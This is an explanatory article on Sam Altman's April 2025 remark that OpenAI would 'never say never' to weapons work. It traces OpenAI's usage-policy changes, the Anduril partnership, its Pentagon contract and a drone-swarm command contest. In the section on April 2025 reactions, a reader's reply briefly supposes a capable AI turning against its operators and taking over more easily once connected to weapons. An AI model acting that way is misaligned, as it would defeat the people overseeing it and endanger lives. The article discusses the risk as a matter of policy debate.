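# Sam Altman's "never say never" on OpenAI and weapons, April 2025

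## OpenAI's rules on military use before the remark, 2023 to 2024

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference at Vanderbilt University that he did not expect to help the Pentagon build a weapons platform "in the foreseeable future" but would "never say never", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Rule Out Helping Pentagon on AI Weapons* (2025). OpenAI had banned all military use of its models until January 2024, and it still banned their use for weapons when he spoke. What the remark left open therefore depends on what those rules covered and how readily the company changed them.

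A weapons platform is a system that carries, aims or fires weapons. An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. An armed drone whose weapons are fired by a remote pilot is a weapons platform but not an autonomous weapon. The wording that people argued over in 2024 concerned weapons in general, autonomous or not.

That wording was in OpenAI's usage policies, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. The company monitors for violations and can cut off customers who break the rules. It alone writes the rules and can change them at any time. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists fourteen revisions since February 2021.

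### The rewrite of 10 January 2024

One of those revisions removed the ban on military use. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* first reported the change and quoted the old and new wording.

| | Until 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
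| Weapons | "weapons development" listed as such an activity | "develop or use weapons" given as an example of harm |
| Armed forces | "military and warfare" listed as such an activity | No mention |

The new text on weapons is, if anything, slightly wider, since it covers use as well as development. The third row, which barred military work, was removed. Read literally, the old rule barred a Pentagon clerk from asking ChatGPT to tidy up a purchase order, because the work was military. The new rule allows this, because it depends on what a customer does with the model, whoever the customer is. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* compared screenshots of the page before and after and found the same change. OpenAI's changelog entry for that day mentions only a clearer text and "more service-specific guidance".

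The old ban was weaker than it looked. In 2023, The Intercept asked OpenAI whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon, and the company would not say. US military personnel already seemed to be using custom ChatGPT bots for paperwork. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* cites a Wired report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon was testing a version of OpenAI's models as early as 2023 through Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. So the rewrite probably changed less in practice than on paper, though it did allow OpenAI to seek military work openly.

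OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. Its spokesman Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that people could remember and apply, and that "Don't harm others" was "broad yet easily grasped". The second reason came out a few days later. OpenAI was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure runs on. The company told The Washington Times (2024) that it had been unclear whether the word "military" in the old policy ruled out such projects, and that it wanted "clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

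Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" at Davos on 16 January, in an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). She said many people thought it would block uses "very much aligned with what we want to see in the world". She mentioned the DARPA project and early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. The DARPA project was part of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also assisting. OpenAI would keep its ban on developing weapons, destroying property or harming people.

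These examples are reasonable, but they don't explain why OpenAI removed the whole phrase. It could have kept the ban on "military and warfare" and added an exception for cybersecurity or medical work. Instead, it dropped the military clause entirely, which allowed many uses besides the ones it cited.

Felix would not say how much military use the new policy allowed. Asked whether the ban on harm covered all of it, he replied that any use "including by the military" to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property was "disallowed". Injuring people and destroying property is most of what an armed force does in combat, so on a broad reading almost all of the old ban remained. On a narrow reading, the rule banned only using the model directly for the harmful act, and allowed its use in planning, intelligence and logistics. Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity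 projects* cited a report in The Information that the new policy would likely allow OpenAI to help Pentagon analysts interpret data or write code, which fits the narrow reading.

### Khlaaf, Myers West and Suchman

Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. She told The Intercept that the company had moved from a standard of safety to one of legality. The old policy named dangerous activities and banned them, while the new one, she said, "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". Weapons development and warfare are both, in her words, "lawful to various extents", so the law is not much of an obstacle to them. The Independent's *OpenAI: ChatGPT company quietly softens ban on using AI for military* quoted a line from the new policy in which OpenAI promised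 customers "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit".

Felix's reply partly answers Khlaaf, because OpenAI still forbade weapons work whether or not it was lawful. For other military uses, Khlaaf seems to be right that the standard had become a legal one. Her underlying worry was that language models are biased and produce false information, and that armed forces relying on them would carry out imprecise operations and kill more civilians. The Intercept printed no response from OpenAI to that concern.

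Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the vagueness of the new text, which she said "raises questions about how OpenAI intends to approach enforcement". She also found the timing notable, given the use of AI systems in the targeting of civilians in Gaza. The closest OpenAI came to explaining enforcement was a blog post, reported by the trade site Army Technology, which said the company could not predict every abusive use and so would "proactively monitor for new abuse trends". Monitoring helps only if the monitors know what counts as abuse, which Felix had just declined to say. Myers West also pointed to Microsoft, a major defense contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software.

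Lucy Suchman, professor emerita of the anthropology of science and technology at Lancaster University and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The Intercept that replacing "military and warfare" with "weapons" left room for OpenAI to "support operational infrastructures" as long as nobody used its models for weapons development in a narrow sense. She thought it would be "disingenuous" for a company to work on "warfighting platforms" and still claim to have no part in weapons. She considered a weapon inseparable from the system that operates it, including command and control. To use a missile, for example, people and machines have to find the target, pass on its position, decide to fire and check the result.

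Semafor reported a case from Ukraine that closely fits her description. Ukrainian forces used software that sifted large amounts of data and quickly alerted artillery crews to nearby Russian targets, which let the crews fire much faster. OpenAI's new rule seemed to permit this kind of data analysis, though here it contributed to the shelling.

Suchman's argument has no natural stopping point, since payroll is also part of the system. Fox Walker, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, told Army Technology that AI could help military leaders with budgeting or non-lethal technology "without causing harm to others or creating new weapons". If Suchman's argument rules out budgeting software, it rules out working with armed forces at all. Some people hold that view, and the old policy came close to it. For those who don't, the useful question is how close a piece of software is to the decision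 to fire. OpenAI had not said how close to that decision it would let its software get. The question was still fairly theoretical in January 2024 because, as The Intercept noted, ChatGPT could not maneuver a drone or fire a missile.

### The tests of October 2024

By autumn 2024, OpenAI was looking for defense customers. Lazzaro (2024), citing Forbes, reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that the company had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps government agencies buy from private companies quickly, in the hope of winning Pentagon work. The Pentagon then had 83 active contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each. None of them named OpenAI, but its models could reach the military through other firms. In August, Microsoft and the data company Palantir had agreed to supply defense and intelligence agencies with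 AI services centered on OpenAI's GPT-4, for use on classified systems. OpenAI got its first contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, in June 2025.

On 24 October 2024, the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) published a statement on how it would choose such work. A proposed use had to pass two tests. It had to comply with the usage policies, which the company summarized as a ban on using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". It also had to fit four values:

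- democratic values, by which OpenAI meant freedom, individual rights and innovation;
- safety, or protecting people from harm;
- responsibility, meaning use for the common good and no infringement of basic rights;
- accountability, which called for oversight, clear usage guidelines and ethical standards.

OpenAI's Product Policy and National Security teams would lead a formal review of each case. The company cited as examples its existing work with DARPA on network defense, with the US Agency for International Development on paperwork and with Los Alamos National Laboratory on bioscience. It could also see itself helping with logistics, translation, scientific research and the study of civilian harm.

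This was more than OpenAI had offered in January, when it had described no review process. But the values are too vague to settle many cases. A reviewer could use "safety" to approve or reject almost any defensive system, depending on whose safety they considered first. OpenAI also described no role for anyone outside the company in the decision. The examples are more informative than the values, and all of them are far from combat.

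### The Anduril partnership

OpenAI moved much closer to weapons work on 4 December 2024, when it announced a partnership with Anduril, a young arms maker whose products include drones, military software and sensor towers that spot incoming drones. The full announcement is in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*.

The two companies would start with counter-drone systems, which track hostile drones and stop them by "detecting and intercepting them while they are airborne", as Stone and Jain of Reuters put it. Operators of these systems have to interpret a lot of data very quickly. Anduril's Lattice software already pulled such data together, and the Pentagon had been experimenting with it in the Pacific and the Middle East. OpenAI's models would be added to Lattice to help operators "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately", according to an Anduril spokesperson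 quoted in Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024). In their announcement, the companies spoke of condensing urgent data, reducing operators' workload and giving them a better picture of what was in the air.

The models needed specialized training for this work, so the companies planned to train them on Anduril's library of data on drone threats and counter-drone operations. OpenAI was thus agreeing to adapt its models to a combat task, which went well beyond selling the Pentagon access to a general chatbot. The plans were still at an early stage. The partners agreed to "explore" how the models could help, and they disclosed no financial terms.

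As described, the system was not an autonomous weapon, because the model would inform a human operator, who would decide. Whether OpenAI was now contributing to a weapons platform is a harder question. The companies wanted to improve the ability of counter-drone systems to "detect, assess and respond" to threats in real time, and the answer depends on what "respond" means. Detecting and assessing are information work, but responding to a drone can mean shooting it down, and a system that does that aims and fires a weapon.

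OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the technology would serve only defensive purposes, according to The Independent's *OpenAI announces weapons company partnership to provide AI tech to military*. A spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the deal was consistent with company policy and did not involve "systems designed to harm others". Al-Sibai quoted that statement in *OpenAI Strikes Deal With Military Contractor to Provide AI for Attack Drones* but did not believe it. The statement has some merit, since a drone has nobody on board. But OpenAI's rules also forbade destroying property, and a drone is property. Presumably the company did not think the rule protected a drone on its way to kill someone, and few people would want it to. Even so, this is an exception to the rule, and neither statement mentions it.

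Some OpenAI employees raised concerns on internal forums the day the deal was announced, in messages seen by The Washington Post and summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. They doubted that the company could limit the technology to use against drones, and asked how it would stop anyone from using it against aircraft with people in them. One accused OpenAI of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, another worried about the company's reputation, and several wanted more transparency. Other employees supported the deal.

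The question about crewed aircraft was fair, since the companies' announcement had listed "legacy manned platforms" alongside drones among the aerial threats facing US and allied forces. Software that helps an operator judge whether a dot on a screen is hostile could also be useful when the dot is a crewed aircraft.

Management replied that the collaboration covered only defensive systems. Executives added that democratically elected governments should have the best technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. Altman said the company was proud to help protect "the people who risk their lives to keep our families and our country safe". According to The Decoder, however, management did not explain what would keep the technology limited to defensive uses once it was part of Anduril's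 software. Anduril was also developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks.

A month before OpenAI's deal with Anduril, its rival Anthropic had also partnered with Palantir to bring its Claude models to US defense and intelligence agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program to identify people in drone footage, and Google declined to continue with it. Objections at OpenAI did not stop the Anduril deal.

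OpenAI revised its usage policies once more, on 29 January 2025, before Altman went to Vanderbilt. In the changelog, it called the revision a clarification of "prohibitions under applicable laws", and it didn't change the policies again until October. In early April 2025, therefore, armies could use OpenAI's models, including to help soldiers decide which drones were a threat, but no customer could use them to develop or use weapons.

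## What Altman said at Vanderbilt on 10 April 2025

Altman gave his answer at the Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats, a yearly national security conference at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. According to Vanderbilt University's *Sam Altman on future AI*, he appeared remotely, on a monitor on the stage next to the moderator, retired general Paul Nakasone. Vanderbilt University's *Leaders gather at Vanderbilt to address national security implications of AI* (2025) reports that the other keynote speakers included two members of Congress and the director of the CIA's Office of Artificial Intelligence, and that the audience included senior people from government, industry and the armed forces. Such an audience was unlikely to think worse of OpenAI for working with the Pentagon.

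Nakasone used to run US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. By April 2025 he was the founding director of Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security, which hosted the summit, and a member of OpenAI's board. He had joined the board in June 2024, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*. Vanderbilt University's *Sam Altman to Open Vanderbilt Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats* (2025), published two months before the event, mentioned both roles, but the university's two reports on the event give only his Vanderbilt title. Altman's interviewer was therefore one of the people responsible for supervising him. That doesn't mean Altman's answer was insincere, but a reporter would have had more reason to follow it up, for instance by asking how far ahead he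 could foresee.

### The question and the answer

No recording or transcript of the conversation seems to be public. The wording comes from two press reports from the same day, by Bloomberg and Investing.com, and only subscribers can read Bloomberg's in full. Investing.com's *Altman on AGI* (2025) reports that Altman was asked whether OpenAI would help develop a weapon system, but it doesn't name the person who asked. It was most likely Nakasone, who was moderating, though the question could have come from the audience. In Bloomberg's version, the question was about helping the Pentagon develop a new weapons platform.

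Altman replied, "I will never say never, because the world could get really weird." According to Investing.com, he continued, "In the foreseeable future, we would not do that," and added that he didn't think "most of the world wants AI making weapons decisions". Bloomberg also paraphrases him as saying that OpenAI might do it if faced with a trade-off among really bad options.

Bloomberg wrote that Altman "didn't expect" to work on such a platform, while Investing.com quoted him as saying that OpenAI "would not". The difference matters because "would not" sounds more like a decision, whereas an expectation can turn out wrong without anyone breaking their word. Since Altman had just declined to rule the work out, it was at most a decision for the time being.

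His answer has five parts, and they commit him to very different things.

| What Altman said | What would contradict it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| He would "never say never" | A permanent promise to stay out of weapons | Any weapons work at all |
| The world "could get really weird" | Nothing OpenAI could do, though weapons work in ordinary times would make this a poor excuse | Weapons work after a great upheaval |
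| OpenAI would not do it "in the foreseeable future" | Helping the Pentagon design an armed drone a few months later | Selling the Pentagon office software, or designing the drone in ten years' time |
| There could be an exception if all the options were really bad | Designing the drone soon, and mainly for the money | Designing it during a war that the United States was losing |
| Most of the world does not want AI making weapons decisions | A worldwide survey in which most people said they did | An OpenAI model choosing targets |

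In the last row, Altman was describing what people want. He didn't say that OpenAI would respect it, so his sentence wouldn't become false if the company later let a model choose targets. Critics could still fairly call him hypocritical, because he would be going against what he believed most people wanted.

Only the third part deals much with OpenAI's conduct, and it is a forecast. The "foreseeable future" has no end date. A contract signed the next month would clearly fall within it, but after two or three years Altman could reasonably say that nobody had foreseen so much change. The exception weakens the forecast further, because OpenAI itself would judge whether its options had become bad enough. A pledge would have needed a fixed term, or at least a condition that someone outside the company could check.

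### Building, supplying and deciding

People use "building weapons" for at least three activities. Altman was asked about building a weapons platform, but his closing remark was about letting AI decide to use force. Neither report has him mentioning a third activity, supplying a model to another company that builds the platform, which is the most likely route for a software company.

These activities can happen separately. If OpenAI's engineers helped design a drone whose remote pilot fires its missiles, the company would be building a weapons platform, but no AI would be making a weapons decision. If a drone manufacturer paid for ordinary access to OpenAI's models and its programmers used them to write aiming software, OpenAI would be a supplier, perhaps without knowing it. If an army sent surveillance reports to a general-purpose model and shelled the targets it picked, AI would be making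 the decisions that Altman said most people didn't want it to make, even though OpenAI had built no weapon.

Altman's forecast, "We would not do that", clearly covers the jointly designed drone. It probably doesn't cover selling model access to the manufacturer's programmers, which is very different from helping to develop a weapon system. It covers the army's use of the model only if "weapon system" includes the software that finds targets, as Lucy Suchman would argue, and not just the hardware that fires. Altman could have had either meaning in mind.

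OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, then four months old, was narrowly a case of supply, because OpenAI had agreed to adapt its models to Anduril's counter-drone systems. Altman presumably didn't count this as helping to develop a weapon system, since he said OpenAI would not do that in the foreseeable future.

Written rules can separate these activities more carefully than a spoken answer can. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces Anthropic's policy for Claude 2, which told customers not to use the model to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons". A customer who used Claude 2 to help sell a missile would have broken that rule even if they had no part in designing the missile.

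OpenAI's usage policies were also stricter than what Altman said. They banned developing or using weapons, with no time limit and no exception for cases where all the options were bad. The American Bazaar's *DoD partners with OpenAI for a $200 million frontier AI pilot project* (2025) reports that the ban was still in place that June. It covered all three activities. The drone manufacturer's programmers would be developing a weapon, and the army would be using one.

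The policies bind customers, whereas Altman was speaking about what OpenAI itself would do. This makes little difference for Pentagon work, since the Pentagon would be a customer using OpenAI's models to develop a weapon. OpenAI would therefore have had to rewrite its rule or make an exception to take the job. In effect, "never say never" meant that it might one day do so. OpenAI had already rewritten its policies in January 2024, so another rewrite was a realistic prospect. Its current policies, in force since 20 November 2026, still forbid weapons development but let OpenAI grant chosen partners exceptions to "certain restrictions", case by case.

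Altman's answer was consistent with the policies in April 2025, because the policies covered what customers could do at the time and he was talking about the future. But someone who had read only the policies would have thought weapons work was ruled out, while Altman made it clear that it was ruled out only for now.

### The rest of the conversation

Altman said OpenAI wanted to be more deeply involved in other national security matters, though some obstacles remained, and that AI was on course to become one of the "most important inputs to national security", according to Investing.com. He called supporting the United States and its allies an "integral part of our mission" and "not some side quest". He thought the speed of change would challenge established thinking about security and called for institutions able to manage something so powerful, including through international coordination.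 He also wanted the United States and other democracies to be the ones who build the future of AI.

Altman's answer about weapons was the main reservation in a talk that otherwise welcomed defense work. He had no objection in principle to helping the military, so he would have needed a separate reason to rule out weapons for good. The only such reason in the press reports is that most people don't want AI making weapons decisions. That is a reason to keep a person in charge of firing, but not a reason to avoid building a drone that a person controls.

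He also talked about open models, which anyone can download and run. He said an American company should provide the ones that most of the world builds on, and he expected them to do far more good than harm. OpenAI can cut off a customer who uses its hosted models to design a missile, but it can't take back a model the customer has downloaded. A company that releases open models may therefore end up supplying weapons makers it has never dealt with.

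Neither of the university's reports on the summit mentions the weapons question or Altman's answer, and neither does the account in The Vanderbilt Hustler, the student newspaper. The Vanderbilt accounts do report that he wanted to work more closely with the government. The Hustler also interviewed Altman and printed his views on ChatGPT in education and his advice to young people. Investing.com gave the weapons answer two sentences in a long article mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

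### Reactions in April 2025

Bloomberg published its story the same morning and led with the weapons answer. It called the remark "the latest sign of a shift" in how AI companies think about working with the defense sector. On 4 February, Google had removed from its AI principles a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025).

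That is a fair reading of the industry, but at OpenAI most of the shift had already happened. The company had dropped its ban on military use fifteen months earlier and had partnered with an arms maker. Altman added a public statement that OpenAI was not permanently ruling out weapons themselves.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thought the forecast would prove wrong. He joked that the foreseeable future gets shorter every time he types the words. He expected OpenAI to end up helping the Pentagon with AI weapons, and he didn't think this would be a bad thing. He argued that the danger comes from developing highly capable AI in the first place, and that people would not lose control of the future through armed robots. He also argued that a country that declined to build them would fall behind rivals without such scruples. He thought it would be an advantage if AI weapons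 frightened everyone.

One reader objected that an AI could take over without an arsenal but would find it easier with one. That seems right, and Mowshowitz doesn't really answer it. A capable AI that turned against its operators would be more dangerous if they had already connected it to weapons, even if the weapons weren't the original problem. He also leaves out a more ordinary worry, which Heidy Khlaaf raised in 2024, that armed forces relying on inaccurate models would kill more civilians.

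### Whether OpenAI should have ruled it out

The case for keeping the option open is strongest in the kind of emergency that Altman's exception seems to describe. If a hostile state deployed AI weapons and the United States had no defense against them, a company that had promised never to help would have to break its promise or stand aside. Google's reason for changing its principles also supports keeping the option open. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quotes Google's argument, from a company blog post, that "democracies should lead in AI development". OpenAI's executives had made much the same argument to their staff after the Anduril deal.

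In 2026, Altman also argued that unelected company leaders should not have as much power as an elected government. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reproduces the exchange. At a staff meeting that year, described in Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*, he argued that if cautious companies step back, rivals with fewer safeguards will supply the Pentagon instead.

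These two arguments are in tension. If a rival can easily replace OpenAI, OpenAI's refusal takes no power from the government, which can buy elsewhere. The public loses only whatever safeguards OpenAI would have insisted on. If no rival can replace it, a refusal would constrain an elected government, but no careless competitor would take OpenAI's place. The argument about rivals seems stronger, since several companies were making capable models in 2025. But it works only if OpenAI would hold to stricter limits than the others once it had a weapons contract, and nobody outside the company could know that in April 2025.

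Critics of Google's reversal made the best case for a firm refusal, and most of it applies to OpenAI. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the old principles a "clear and bold commitment" and the reference to human rights that replaced them "almost meaningless". *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, similarly complained that the vague new language would let Google pursue military weapons and surveillance. Employees and journalists can tell when a company breaks a clear promise not to work on weapons, but Altman's answer gave them very little to check.

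In Amnesty International USA's *Global* (2025), Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, called Google's decision a "dangerous precedent" after years in which the company had accepted that its AI should not contribute to human rights violations. Each company that drops a refusal makes it easier for the next to do so and strengthens the argument about rivals. By this reasoning, OpenAI's refusal would have been worth more in April 2025 than before, because Google had just given up its own.

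Google's promise stood for more than six years after the company made it in 2018, and when the company withdrew it in 2025, critics could point to the exact passage it had removed. The withdrawal does suggest that a chief executive who says "never say never" is at least being candid about how long such promises tend to last.

Altman could also have taken a middle course by promising that no OpenAI model would ever decide when to fire a weapon, while still saying "never say never" about building weapons platforms. By his own account, most of the world would have agreed with that promise. The emergency argument is about building weapons, and it gives much less support to letting AI decide when to fire them.

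## The first Pentagon contract and the drone-swarm contest, June 2025 to February 2026

On 16 June 2025, two months after Altman spoke at Vanderbilt, OpenAI and the Pentagon announced a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. This kind of contract covers trial versions of a technology and falls outside the ordinary purchasing rules. According to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at the start and had the option to spend the rest if it wanted more work.

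The Pentagon said the contract was meant to tackle problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", the Washington Times reported. OpenAI (2025) wrote almost entirely about enterprise work, meaning office work, and never used the word "warfighting" in its announcement. The company expected to help service members and their families get health care, make purchasing data easier to search, and support "proactive cyber defense". A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that OpenAI would also prototype AI agents, which carry out routine tasks with little supervision.

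Warfighting doesn't have to involve weapons. Planning fuel deliveries to a front-line unit, for example, would probably count as warfighting. An OpenAI official also told Breaking Defense that every use had to follow the company's usage policies, which banned developing or using weapons. By that account, the agreement was compatible with Altman's forecast.

Sources differ on when the agreement began. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* dates it to July 2025, along with similar agreements for Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. But the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award in June and said that others would follow within weeks. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) listed all four companies by 15 July. June is therefore the right date for OpenAI's award, and July is probably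 right for the group as a whole. The work was due to finish in July 2026, so reports of a "one-year" deal understate its length by about a month.

### What the contract required

The Intercept sued for the contract papers under the Freedom of Information Act and by September 2026 had obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The papers match the Pentagon's description more closely than OpenAI's. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications included warfighting and automated decisions as well as logistics and intelligence.

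The companies also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give them test data for military tasks, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. They would brief officials on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Their engineers and policy staff would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The companies would also forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. Her concern is reasonable, because a company that warns the Pentagon against using its next model may lose a sale.

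Under the contracts, this exchange was expected to help refine the companies' models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, took the last phrase to mean that the companies had agreed to build autonomous systems for the military, long before some of them declared firm limits on autonomous weapons. The phrase doesn't quite support that, because refining a model for work on autonomous systems could mean teaching it to read the maintenance logs of a driverless supply truck or to find targets for an armed drone. The Pentagon later added deliverables to the contracts, and the government blacked out their descriptions.

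When asked about the papers, OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans pointed to the red lines the company announced in February 2026. They came eight months after the June 2025 deal, so they don't explain what OpenAI thought it had agreed to at the time. The company had accepted terms broad enough to cover software for drones, and its usage policies were the main public barrier to weapons work under those terms.

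### The weapons clause after October 2025

OpenAI rewrote the policies on 29 October 2025 as a single set of rules for all its products. The new rules barred customers from using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The 2024 rule had mentioned only developing and using weapons. The new one added buying them and explicitly included conventional weapons. Read literally, it would bar a Pentagon buyer from asking ChatGPT to compare two bids for rifles.

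The clause may never have bound the Pentagon so tightly. In February 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, an internal Pentagon platform used by three million military and civilian staff, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Some of those staff work in weapons procurement. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that the agreement for this platform lifted many of OpenAI's usage restrictions but kept some safeguards.

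In a letter to Amnesty International that May, OpenAI (2026) described its policies as restrictions on "commercial users" and said that its agreement with the Pentagon contained the red lines. Somewhat confusingly, it also said the restrictions apply to "users and deployments" of its services in general. But in June 2025 an OpenAI official had said plainly that the usage policies governed all work under the Pentagon contract. A year later, anyone who wanted to know what the Pentagon could do with OpenAI's models had to look at the contracts, which are mostly secret.

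The weapons clause is unchanged in the current policies, but customers now need OpenAI's approval for any national security use. The policies refer them to principles that the company published in July 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says these principles also cover its existing Pentagon work. Under the principles, uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", but they need closer scrutiny the nearer they come to the use of force. OpenAI requires "appropriate human judgment" over force, but a human doesn't have to decide every action a system takes. People could instead set the type of target, the area and the time limit in advance.

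With OpenAI's approval, a partner may be able to use the company's models to help choose targets, but a customer who reads only the list of banned uses will think the models have nothing to do with weapons.

### The drone-swarm contest

In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a contest that came much closer to the question Altman had been asked. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, ran it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops the military's use of drones in large numbers. DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that would turn a commander's spoken, typed or touch commands into "machine execution" by a fleet of unmanned vehicles.

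At present, a drone needs at least one trained operator for anything beyond basic tasks. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) explains that the Pentagon wanted any service member to be able to direct a group of vehicles in plain English. Companies had until 25 January to apply. Those chosen had to start testing within ten days and then pass increasingly difficult trials over about six months. Anyone who failed a trial was eliminated. The Pentagon promised successful entrants follow-on contracts to supply the software at scale.

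Michael Dodd, DIU's acting deputy director, said the software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the vehicles. The Decoder, summarizing reporting by Bloomberg, describes five phases of the contest, which begin with software development and go on to real-world tests, with later phases that include finding targets and eventually attacking them.

On 13 February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two defense technology companies that the Pentagon had picked to compete. The Decoder names one as Applied Intuition. Two people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or "targeting authority".

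### One spoken order

DIU's guidance to entrants included an order for vehicles to hold their position unless a threat crosses "Line Bravo". A lieutenant might give a similar order, such as "Drones one to four, wait north of the bridge and destroy any tank that crosses Line Bravo."

| Step | What happens | OpenAI's technology, according to Bloomberg's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Software picks the lieutenant's words out of the noise and turns them into text | Yes |
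| Translation | A model turns the text into instructions: four vehicles, a waiting area, a boundary, a type of target and permission to attack | Yes |
| Flight | Software plans routes, keeps the drones apart and adjusts if one of them fails | No |
| Choice of target | A drone's camera picks up a vehicle south of the line, and software or a person judges whether it is a hostile tank | No |
| Release of a weapon | A drone fires, or flies into the tank and explodes | No |

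The evidence for a boundary after the second step is the account of two people whom Bloomberg did not name, and OpenAI's agreements with its partners don't seem to be public. The boundary is also less clear than it looks in a table, because DIU wanted the orchestrator to turn a short order into a detailed plan for several vehicles. The lieutenant hasn't said whether all four drones should attack the first tank or what to do if the tank turns back. If OpenAI's model fills in those details, it is already planning the attack. If it passes the order on nearly word for word and other software fills them in, the sources' description is accurate.

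A mistake in translation would also carry through to the last step, so OpenAI's model could get someone killed without having any authority over targets. If the model drops the words "that crosses Line Bravo", the drones have permission to attack any tank, including a friendly one. The obvious safeguard is for the software to show the lieutenant its version of the order and wait for a yes. DIU did ask for something similar, requiring entrants to give operators a realistic picture of what the vehicles were doing and prevent "false assumptions of control".

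Even in a simple test, it can be hard to tell whether a person or the software chose the targets. On 8 January 2026, in what appears to have been a related effort, the military had one leader drone and three expendable drones strike three simulated tanks almost at once. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both accounts could be true if the operator marked three tanks and the leader drone then had to find them.

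### Whether translation counts as building a weapons platform

The best argument for OpenAI is that translating an order leaves the decision with the person who gave it. The lieutenant decides to destroy tanks, as an officer giving orders by radio would, and people don't generally call radio manufacturers weapons makers. The same voice software could direct drones looking for survivors after an earthquake. The Decoder reports that some defense officials worried about putting generative AI into weapons platforms and wanted to limit it to translating commands, the role OpenAI reportedly took. In that role, OpenAI's model wouldn't make the weapons decisions that Altman said most of the world wanted to keep from AI.

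But the question at Vanderbilt was about helping to build a weapons platform. A swarm that attacks on command is a weapons platform, and its user controls it through the voice software. Lucy Suchman's point that a weapon can't be separated from its command system applies directly here, because the command system was the product the Pentagon wanted to buy.

The comparison with radios depends on how much OpenAI did for its partners, since a radio manufacturer sells the same radio to everyone. OpenAI was in much the same position if Applied Intuition only paid for access to an ordinary model, though OpenAI's own rules still forbade the use of its services for weapons. But if OpenAI's engineers adapted the model to military orders, they were helping to develop part of a weapon. Bloomberg's word "partnered" suggests OpenAI did more than make an ordinary sale, but doesn't show how much more.

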